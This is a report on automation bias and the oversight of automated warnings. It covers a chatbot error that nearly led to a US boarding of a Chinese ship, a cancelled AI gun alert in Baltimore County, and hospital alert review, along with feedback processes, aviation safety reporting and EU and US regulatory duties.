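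The shipping journalist Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises the account CNN's sources gave. An analyst in Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

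Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN on how far the operation went. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

All of this comes from four anonymous sources, and the many later articles repeat CNN's account without confirming it. The Pentagon and the command concerned did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which runs US military operations in the region, had not commented when the article was published. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying.

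If the account in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* is right, checks failed at several points. The analyst reportedly did not notice the error before passing the report on. Commanders then treated the report as accurate, and its familiar format gave them little reason to suspect that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. Nobody appears to have traced that claim to its source until forces were already moving.

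Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but Keating also notes that CNN's report doesn't reveal exactly how the analyst used AI or how officials found the error. The analyst ignored contrary evidence if the manifest plainly listed harmless goods, but a careful analyst could have made the same mistake if the data were ambiguous. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, said that bad officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the information came from.

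An AI-assisted report should identify the source of each important claim and mark the claims that AI produced. Before anyone uses force based on the report, a second analyst who hasn't seen the chatbot's answer should read the original data. Experts also need to check a random sample of AI-assisted reports, including those that led to no operation. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, but a few known cases can't show how common such errors are.

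*Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) reports that three US senators asked for investigations into those failures. Their letter said that professional standards should ensure no intelligence report goes out with AI-generated errors. No procedure can guarantee that, so a required source check and a measured error rate are more realistic goals. Both require staff, and the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

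## Running the feedback process inside an organisation

Outcome checks, replies and repairs continue only while specific people have the time and authority to do them. In a small organisation one person may hold several of the roles below, but each role needs a named holder and a deputy.

| Role | Job | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the warning | Knows why it exists and proposes changes | Nobody dares to change it |
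| Daily reader | Reads reports, looks up the cases, replies | Faults that users notice stay in an inbox |
| Analyst | Calculates accuracy and reliance from the record | Meetings run on anecdotes |
| Review group | Settles disputes between operators, developers and maintenance staff | Whoever asked for the warning keeps it |
| Duty officer | Can switch a warning off at once | A faulty warning runs until the next meeting |

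The duty officer can't wait for a committee or an owner who is asleep. At one US hospital group, an anaesthetic alert that went live by mistake reached more than 500 patient encounters an hour until staff corrected it.

Switching a warning off is also risky. In Guam, the settings that disabled the low-altitude warning dated from 1993 and were still in force when the airliner crashed in 1997. The duty officer should tell operators immediately, because they may take silence to mean that nothing is wrong, and should keep the warning running in the background. The review group should have to renew the decision every week until someone repairs or retires the warning. If a missed fault could kill someone, a substitute such as hourly manual checks must start when the warning is switched off.

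### A calendar and its cost

Each meeting needs only a few figures. The figures below for the monthly meeting come from the invented example, with operators who respond like those at site A.

| When | Who | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Every working day | Reader | New reports, reports still waiting for a reply, warnings that have surged or stopped |
| Every month | Review group, owners, analyst | 500 warnings, 30% of them right; operators acted on 80% of right and 40% of false ones; known misses; overdue repairs |
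| Every year | The same people and a senior manager | Sensitivity, operators' unaided skill, and the owner and purpose of every warning |
| After every software change | Owner, analyst | Results of test cases, warnings per day before and after, faults the new version would have missed |

The last row depends on someone knowing that the software has changed. Rubins and colleagues explain that Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt use an automatic email that lists each day's changes to the alerts' text and logic. An analyst who sees a sudden jump in warnings can then check whether it followed an edit.

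Published programmes give a rough idea of the staff time needed. The team at Mass General Brigham has two doctors, four application coordinators and two data scientists. It spends an hour to an hour and a half a day on override comments, or about 250 to 375 hours a year if that figure means one person's time. Vanderbilt's Clickbusters volunteers and organisers together spent very roughly two to seven hours on each alert they reviewed, so a yearly review of 100 alerts could take 200 to 700 hours.

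Maintenance budgets may be much smaller. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites research in which 94 new drug alerts cost $23,694 to $48,668 to create, and annual upkeep cost another 10% to 20% of that. Upkeep for all 94 therefore cost at most about $9,700 a year, which would pay for about one hour of staff time per alert at $100 an hour.

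None of these figures includes outcome checks, which probably take the most staff time. In the invented example, checking all 500 warnings and 950 of the silent cases at ten minutes each would take about 240 hours a month, or one and a half full-time jobs. Checking 100 warnings and 300 silent cases would take 67 hours. The predictive value would then have a 95% interval of 22% to 40% each month, which is wide but usable. The silent sample would contain only one or two faults a month, too few to estimate sensitivity, so sensitivity appears only in the yearly review, which can use the whole year's sample of about 19 faults.

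### What holds back improvement at one Boston hospital

The same study, published in October 2026, describes what happens to such a calendar in practice. It draws on interviews with 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital, part of Mass General Brigham, conducted between September 2023 and March 2024. Fifteen were clinicians who receive alerts, four sat on the committees that approve them, two were doctors who help design them, and one worked in information systems.

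The sample is small and partly self-selected. An email to about 444 clinicians brought four positive replies, and the researchers found the other 11 through colleagues. The interviews can suggest problems to look for but can't show how common those problems are, even within the hospital.

The hospital's information systems team meets monthly to discuss alerts that users rarely accept, usually 1% of the time or less. It takes some of them back to the committee that approved them, which often requested the alerts itself and is reluctant to lose them. The hospital retires between zero and two alerts a month from a pool of thousands. Even at two a month, it would retire only about 1% of a pool of 2,000 in a year.

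One remedy is to let the people who requested a warning argue for keeping it, but not decide alone. The review group could also set a deadline. If it has not decided by its second meeting, a warning about a minor matter moves to a list that interrupts nobody, while a warning about a serious danger stays on the screen.

A low acceptance rate is a reasonable way to choose alerts for review, but it isn't enough to decide what to do with them. By the threshold rule, even a warning that is right 1% of the time is worth acting on if a timely response does more than 99 times as much good as a needless one does harm. Conversely, a useless alert that busy clinicians accept 5% of the time may never be reviewed.

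Clinicians and administrators also defined success differently. Clinicians wanted alerts that changed a patient's care. The hospital's wider administration counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed and gave accurate information, and the information systems member called a 20% acceptance rate "really good".

Committee members described a strong fear of missing something. One said that colleagues favoured aggressive alerts because they did not trust clinicians to act without them, and worried about a citation from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. The fear is understandable, because people can blame a committee if it retires an alert and a patient then comes to harm, whereas nobody gets the blame for an alert that wastes ten seconds thousands of times. A review group can defend its decisions more easily if it records its evidence and reasons.

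Organisations can also use alerts as a cheap substitute for fixing how work is done. The hospital used alerts to make clinicians complete the list of medicines that patients took at home, when it could have hired and trained pharmacy technicians to help. Adjusting the alert's threshold would not solve that problem.

Slow updates and lax review make the problem worse. Updating the alerts to match a new policy on contrast dye for scans took months, partly because committees met monthly and could refer questions to one another. The information systems member admitted the team had "slacked a bit" in reviewing alerts after release.

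One of the doctors who help design alerts knew of no way for users to give feedback except a comment section, where most of the comments were angry. Yet Rubins and colleagues had described feedback links on every alert across Mass General Brigham in 2022. The links may have changed since, or they may be the comment section the doctor meant. If a doctor who helps design alerts had overlooked them, many clinicians probably had too.

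### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

At Kenwood High School in Maryland, reviewers correctly cancelled a false gun alert within two minutes, but armed police still came.

Baltimore County's schools use software from a company called Omnilert that searches camera footage for objects resembling guns. The company's staff check each detection before forwarding it. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the school system's safety department then either cancels the alert or validates it and calls the police. Other staff receive the alerts only "for awareness purposes". The update gives this timeline for 20 October 2025:

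| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The system issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a facilitator with the police department review and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | Police arrive, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon |

The student in the picture, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been eating Doritos. He said police pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and published its findings the following month.

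The handover from the reviewers to the principal failed first. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation came in another text. The Inspector General found that someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook it. The principal said they noticed it only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

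The second failure was between the school and the police. Ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked for the police department. The department's facilitator had helped cancel the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it, but the response still went ahead. According to WMAR, the Inspector General warned that the school system loses control of alert notifications once police are involved.

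In Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers also allege that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active. If so, the officer was relying on an image that would not update to show the cancellation.

The school system said it had trained principals before the software went live, but provided no attendance logs, so the Inspector General could not confirm this. Investigators learned that there had been only a few meetings and no individual training.

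Authority was also unclear. The school system expected administrators to work with the central safety office, and the principal tried to reach safety staff. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, an article on a compliance blog, reports that the Inspector General also identified a failure in the delegation of authority. The reviewers could cancel an alert in the software but could not stop someone else from acting on it.

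Forbidding principals to call the police would be dangerous, because a principal who sees a gun should call at once. A better rule would apply only to people passing on an alert. They would have to check its current status before calling, and whoever takes the call would have to ask for that status.

The Inspector General recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff and police twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators in November 2025. Training is probably the weakest of these measures, because people must remember it during a rare and frightening event. The app could do more if it stamps "cancelled" across the image. The Lawyers' Committee proposes that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system and that dispatchers verify an alert's status before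 sending officers. These steps could have stopped the police response even after the principal's mistake.

Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded over two years required a call to the police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the schools, and fewer than four would need police. The students' lawsuit, filed in November 2026, overstates the problem by describing more than 99% of alerts as false positives, since some alerts concerned replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. Still, a principal who knew these figures would have had good reason to check before calling anyone.

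According to the lawsuit, the software also put the probability of a gun at 90%. If forwarded alerts usually carried figures like that, the figures were far too high, and a reliability table would have shown the error.

Omnilert's own system recorded nothing after 7:06. An analyst who used only that log would count the case as a false alarm that reviewers caught quickly. The record has to continue until someone confirms that nobody is responding. A drill could test for the same weakness. Staff would issue a practice alert, cancel it, and then send the original picture to a school officer to see whether the officer asks about the alert's status. Dispatchers have to know about the drill so that they don't send a patrol car.

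### What keeps people reporting

Besides an easy way to report problems, people need a reply. It can be a refusal, as long as it gives the reason.

The best way to encourage feedback is to show users the repairs it has led to. Rubins and colleagues describe a user at a small community hospital who commented that an alert was unhelpful. The alert prompted doctors to restore a patient's missing "primary team". The staff who read the comment contacted the user and learned that the hospital was too small to assign such teams, so the alert appeared for every patient. With the agreement of the hospital's leaders, they switched it off there. An organisation can publish a short monthly list of such repairs, naming the people who reported the problems if they agree.

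It also helps if some of the people who read reports still do the operators' job. Doctors on the Mass General Brigham team use the feedback links themselves when they see patients.

### When one log serves both learning and discipline

Suppose an operator in the invented example overrides a correct warning, writes "probably the lorry again", and the bearing fails. A developer can learn from the note that operators have learned to ignore real warnings because of false alarms near the loading bay, but in a disciplinary hearing the note is an admission of fault. If the organisation punishes the operator, colleagues will start writing "will monitor" instead of their real reasons, or dismantling every pump that draws a warning, even when it doesn't need repair.

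Almog's experiment with freelance workers suggests that a promise not to misuse the log may not be enough. Organisations can separate the two uses more firmly by controlling who can connect an entry to a person. The analyst sees codes instead of names, and someone outside the line of management keeps the key. Many airlines handle recorded flight data this way. A "gatekeeper", often a pilot from the union, can ask a crew what happened, while managers see only the events. Codes give little protection in a small team, because the time of an entry identifies anyone who works alone at night. Managers of small teams should therefore see only combined figures.

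Disciplinary cases then need their own starting point, such as a complaint or an accident investigation, and a list of punishable conduct published in advance. The list could include falsifying a record or deliberately ignoring warnings, but it should not include honest misjudgements. Before deciding a case, the organisation can ask several colleagues what they would have done with the same information, without telling them the outcome. In the Baltimore case, it could show other principals the same messages on a phone. If several overlooked the cancellation, punishing one principal would not fix the fault.

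This protection may shield someone who is repeatedly careless. The keyholder therefore needs a duty to act when an operator is a continuing danger, and operators should know about that duty from the start. An organisation also cannot promise to keep its records from a court. The Baltimore lawsuit names individual school and police officials as well as the company. The employer can honestly make promises only about its own use of the log.

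### How the process decays

When the owner of a warning (the person who asked for it) leaves the organisation, the warning keeps running as before, so nobody notices that it has no owner until someone has to make a decision about it. Early signs are a review date that passes without a decision or a question to the owner that goes unanswered for a week. Comparing the list of owners with the staff directory every month takes a few minutes and catches most departures sooner.

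Targets can do damage even when the figures improve. In the invented example, a manager who has promised to halve the number of warnings could do so by dropping the weakest band, but this would also remove 45 correct warnings. The early sign is that someone approves a threshold change without an estimate of the faults it will miss, especially shortly before the target is due. A safer target combines a reduction in false alarms with a limit on additional misses.

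People stop sending reports when they stop getting replies. Replies usually slow down before they stop, so whoever reads the reports should track the wait for a reply every week. The number of reports can hold steady for a while even as people give up. If 30 people sent 40 reports in January and eight people sent 40 in June, most of the January senders have stopped reporting.

A later fall in reports could also mean that the warnings have improved. To tell the difference, the analyst can check what share of the false alarms found by random outcome checks operators had also reported. Suppose the checks find 40 false alarms in each of two quarters, and operators had reported 12 of them in the first quarter and four in the second. Chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in twenty, so it is more likely that operators still see the false alarms but no longer bother to report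 them.

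## Sharing findings between users, suppliers and regulators

An organisation can run its feedback process well and still miss a fault that is rare at its own site. It may also find a fault but be unable to explain it, because only the supplier can see the software's logic.

### Why one site often cannot find a fault alone

Suppose an update makes the invented system miss one kind of bearing fault, which occurs once in 50,000 cases. A site that checks 10,000 cases a month will have about 2.4 of these misses a year. If staff need to see three before they suspect a pattern, they have a 43% chance of seeing that many within a year, assuming they discover every miss. If breakdowns reveal only one miss in five, the chance falls to about 1%. Even at that lower discovery rate, twenty such sites that shared their findings would have a better than 99% chance.

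Pooling also helps when outcomes are scarce. One site that checks 950 silent cases in a month and finds five faults can only estimate its sensitivity as between 56% and 90%. If twenty sites each did the same and found 100 faults in total, the interval for the group would be 71% to 79%.

Sites that pool their findings should keep each site's results separate, because a combined figure can hide differences between sites, just as it can between pumps and fans. They should also agree on definitions and follow-up periods. Without common definitions, they may argue about what counts as a case, as Epic and its critics did over sepsis. Cardoso and colleagues recommend combining small independent studies because the pooled results can show where a model performs poorly, and often provide more evidence than the tests done for regulatory approval.

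A second site can also help locate the cause of a problem. A hospital that sees strange warnings may not know whether to blame its own settings, its data or the supplier's code. If another hospital has the same problem with the same version but different settings, the code is the most likely cause. If hospitals on the previous version don't have the problem, the update probably introduced it.

### What a contract should secure

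Customers have the most influence over a supplier before they sign a contract. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, wants buyers to decide who may switch a device off and how to tell if it has failed.

| Subject | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Scores and versions | Score, threshold and software version for every case, including silent ones, in a form the customer can export and keep |
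| Changes | Advance notice, a description of the cases affected, and time to run the old and new versions side by side |
| Reports | Time limits for a reply, a temporary fix and an explanation |
| Faults found elsewhere | Prompt notice of faults that other customers have reported |
| Publication | Permission to publish accuracy figures and faults, and to share them with other customers and regulators |
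| Switching off | The right to stop the warning at once, without a penalty |

Cardoso and colleagues suggest that service levels should depend on how severe a problem is. For example, a supplier might have four hours to reply to a report of missed dangers, and five working days for a confusing label. The contract should define a reply as a named person's account of what they have checked; otherwise an automatic email would meet the deadline.

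Customers can't rely on a regulator to tell them about every update. In the United States, a manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can agree in advance on a plan for changing a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), changes that follow the plan don't need a new submission. The plan includes some labelling or notification requirements, but a hospital also needs to know which of its patients will get different results.

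A supplier can reasonably ask for 30 days to comment on results before publication. It should not be able to forbid publication, and the 30 days should not apply to a dangerous fault.

Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system will soon need a similar written agreement with the companies that provide its models and components. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the supplier needs. The requirement doesn't extend to customers, so a hospital or factory that buys the finished system still has to negotiate its own access. Small customers have little bargaining power, so it makes sense for them to negotiate as a group.

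### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington. The pilots told their company, but airlines had no way to share such reports. Six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 hit the same mountain after the same kind of misunderstanding, and all 92 people on board died (NASA, 2021).

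In 1975 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme that received no reports in its first six months. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union objected to the FAA receiving the information. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no such powers, has received the reports through the FAA-funded Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

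NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with figures up to December 2023, describes how a report moves through the system:

1. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers, maintenance technicians and others report online or by post.
2. Two analysts read each report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and can issue an alert if they see a hazard.
3. They group reports of the same event and choose which ones need a fuller analysis. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions.
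4. NASA removes everything that identifies the reporter. It sends back the top strip of the form, with the reporter's name and the date, as proof that they reported.
5. The finished record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

The reporter also receives limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

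- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

This waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties, so it doesn't protect a pilot from an employer or a lawsuit. NASA notes that air traffic controllers have a separate programme.

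ASRS sends urgent alert bulletins and less urgent notices to whoever can fix a hazard, but it can't order them to act. It discusses some of these bulletins and notices in a monthly call with the FAA. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport responded to a notice by agreeing to enlarge and move a painted cross that people might overlook in bad weather. Another notice led the FAA to find that two charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern. From 2014 to 2023, ASRS issued roughly one alert for every 600 reports. It also publishes lessons from the reports in a monthly newsletter.

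### What voluntary reports cannot show

ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%. The pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the fall doesn't mean flying became safer. Dividing reports by flights would not give an accident or error rate either, because nobody knows what share of events people report. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns that people often mistake the reports for a statistically valid dataset.

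One good report can be enough to correct a chart, but reports can't show how often pilots follow a wrong warning, even when there are two million of them. NASA also destroys the original reports to protect reporters, after which nobody can match a report to the flight's recorded data. A similar system for automated warnings should therefore remove names but keep the software version, settings and score, as long as these don't identify the reporter.

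US hospitals are beginning to build something similar for AI. In August 2026 ECRI (2026) extended its Problem Reporting Network to capture and investigate AI errors in patient care. In December ECRI announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. In November it was still looking for hospitals to take part, so it is too early to judge the results. Monitoring could supply the rates that voluntary reports can't, provided the hospitals also check cases without a warning.

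### Duties in the European Union

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in its Annex III, such as the triage of emergency patients. They also include AI in products, such as many medical devices, that need an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. The table summarises the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The dates reflect *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official version of the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026.

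| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Suppliers must design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stay aware of automation bias | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 26 | Organisations that use the system must follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and report serious incidents | The same dates |
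| 72 | Suppliers must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life | 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Suppliers must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or sooner for deaths (10 days) and serious disruption of critical infrastructure (2 days) | 2 August 2026 |

Articles 72 and 73 formally apply already, but in December 2026 they probably bind almost nobody, because the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until the later dates. The Act also exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital could install a diagnostic system in early 2028 and use it for years outside all four articles. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

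Medical devices are a partial exception to Article 73. Suppliers report deaths and injuries under the EU's medical device law, so Article 73 requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission may limit how Article 14 applies to products whose own safety law offers equivalent protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply.

The July amendment stopped all four articles from applying directly to factory machinery. The Commission must write the relevant requirements of Articles 14, 72 and 73 into machinery law by 2 August 2028. The amendment does not include Article 26 in that list, so factories may never have the same duties as hospitals. A pump warning meant only to save repair costs would probably fall outside these rules, because AI used solely to optimise performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger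 people.

### Duties in the United States

The FDA regulates AI in health care only if it counts as a medical device. By June 2026 the agency had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service. Manufacturers have to report adverse events. Under federal rules (21 CFR Part 803), hospitals have to tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days if a device may have caused or contributed to a death.

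The FDA does not generally require manufacturers to keep measuring an AI device's accuracy after release, although it can require this for particular devices. In January 2025 it published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers a device's whole life. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes its advice that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". Such guidance is not binding, even when final. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list, the lower of its two priority lists. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 financial year.

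The FDA is still working out how to monitor AI devices after release. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure their performance in real use. Congress has since ordered it to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee these devices once they are released. In August 2026 it also asked for views on monitoring devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

Much decision-support software is not legally a medical device. A 2016 law excludes software that gives recommendations to health professionals if it meets certain criteria, one of which is that the professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The duty to report adverse events does not apply to software that meets them.

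Lawyers disagree about how the new guidance treats urgent decisions. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* says the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias and time pressure, which widens the exemption. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, from the law firm AGG, says the guidance still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device and still warns about automation bias. The most likely explanation, from the National Law Review, is that the FDA deleted most of this language from one criterion, perhaps leaving one sentence there by mistake, and added similar language to the criterion about independent review. The supplier of an urgent sepsis alert should therefore not assume that the alert is exempt.

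### Would these duties reveal over-reliance?

Each month, operators at site B in the invented example follow 182 false warnings and override 72 correct ones. No authority would hear of this unless someone suffered serious harm.

Once serious harm has occurred, the definitions of a reportable incident are broad enough to include over-reliance. The AI Act covers an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to harm "directly or indirectly", and the US rules on device reports include user error. But someone has to suspect that the system played a part before they will report it. If a doctor withholds antibiotics because no sepsis alert appeared, the patient's record shows a doctor's decision, and the software's log shows nothing unusual. Under-reliance is even harder to detect. When a doctor overrides a correct alert and the patient dies, the software worked as designed, so the supplier may see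 nothing to report.

Article 14 comes closest to addressing the problem because it mentions automation bias. However, it covers what the system's design allows people to do, and a supplier might try to satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual. Article 26 requires organisations to monitor a system based on its instructions, which may not mention overrides or outcome checks. The Act also includes a separate duty to support staff's knowledge of AI, but this duty now explicitly does not require guaranteeing any particular level of knowledge.

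Article 72 is more promising. It requires suppliers to collect data that lets them check whether a system still meets the Act's design requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight. To show that people can still oversee a system, a supplier would probably need to know how often they follow its mistakes. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. If the template included the shares of right and wrong outputs that operators act on, suppliers would have to consider over-reliance before anyone was hurt.

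The US exemption for decision-support software has a similar gap. It depends on whether a doctor can review the reasons for a recommendation, but nobody has to check afterwards whether doctors do. For now, measuring over-reliance is voluntary.

### Privacy, liability and trade secrets

Privacy is probably the easiest obstacle to overcome, because sites rarely need to exchange individual records. Each site can calculate the same table of warnings, responses and outcomes and share only the totals, after merging any groups small enough to identify someone. Cardoso and colleagues also suggest federated learning, which trains software on records from several hospitals without the records leaving each hospital.

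The amended AI Act allows suppliers and users to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias, but only if they don't pass it to other parties. Hospitals could use this provision to compare a warning's accuracy between ethnic groups, but they would have to pool the results rather than the records.

Liability can discourage hospitals and suppliers from sharing findings. A hospital that reports a fault creates evidence that a patient's lawyer might use, and a supplier that warns its customers admits to a defect. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 partly addresses this by keeping many of the reports that hospitals send to registered safety organisations out of lawsuits. The Act does not protect the patient's medical record, which is a reasonable compromise because patients can still find out what happened to them. It does less for suppliers, although a supplier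 that knew about a fault and stayed silent would usually look worse in court than one that warned its customers.

A supplier can fairly refuse to publish its code, and customers seldom need it, because they can check calibration and detect drift with only the scores, versions and outcomes. To find the cause of a fault, an independent expert can examine the logic under a confidentiality agreement. The EU's AI Office can order companies to provide access and explanations, but only for the systems it supervises, mainly those where the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on.

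Suppliers' worry about misleading comparisons is more reasonable. Even a good detector will have a low predictive value at a site where faults are rare, and a competitor could quote that figure without mentioning how rare they are. Sites should therefore publish the base rate and sensitivity alongside the predictive value.

Sharing also costs money, and the site that investigates a fault pays for work that benefits everyone else. In 2023 ASRS received 408 reports per working day. Reading each report twice would take 68 hours a day, even if each reading took only five minutes. A few sites that use the same software can start much more cheaply by exchanging monthly totals and a list of confirmed faults, which requires no new law if their contracts allow it.
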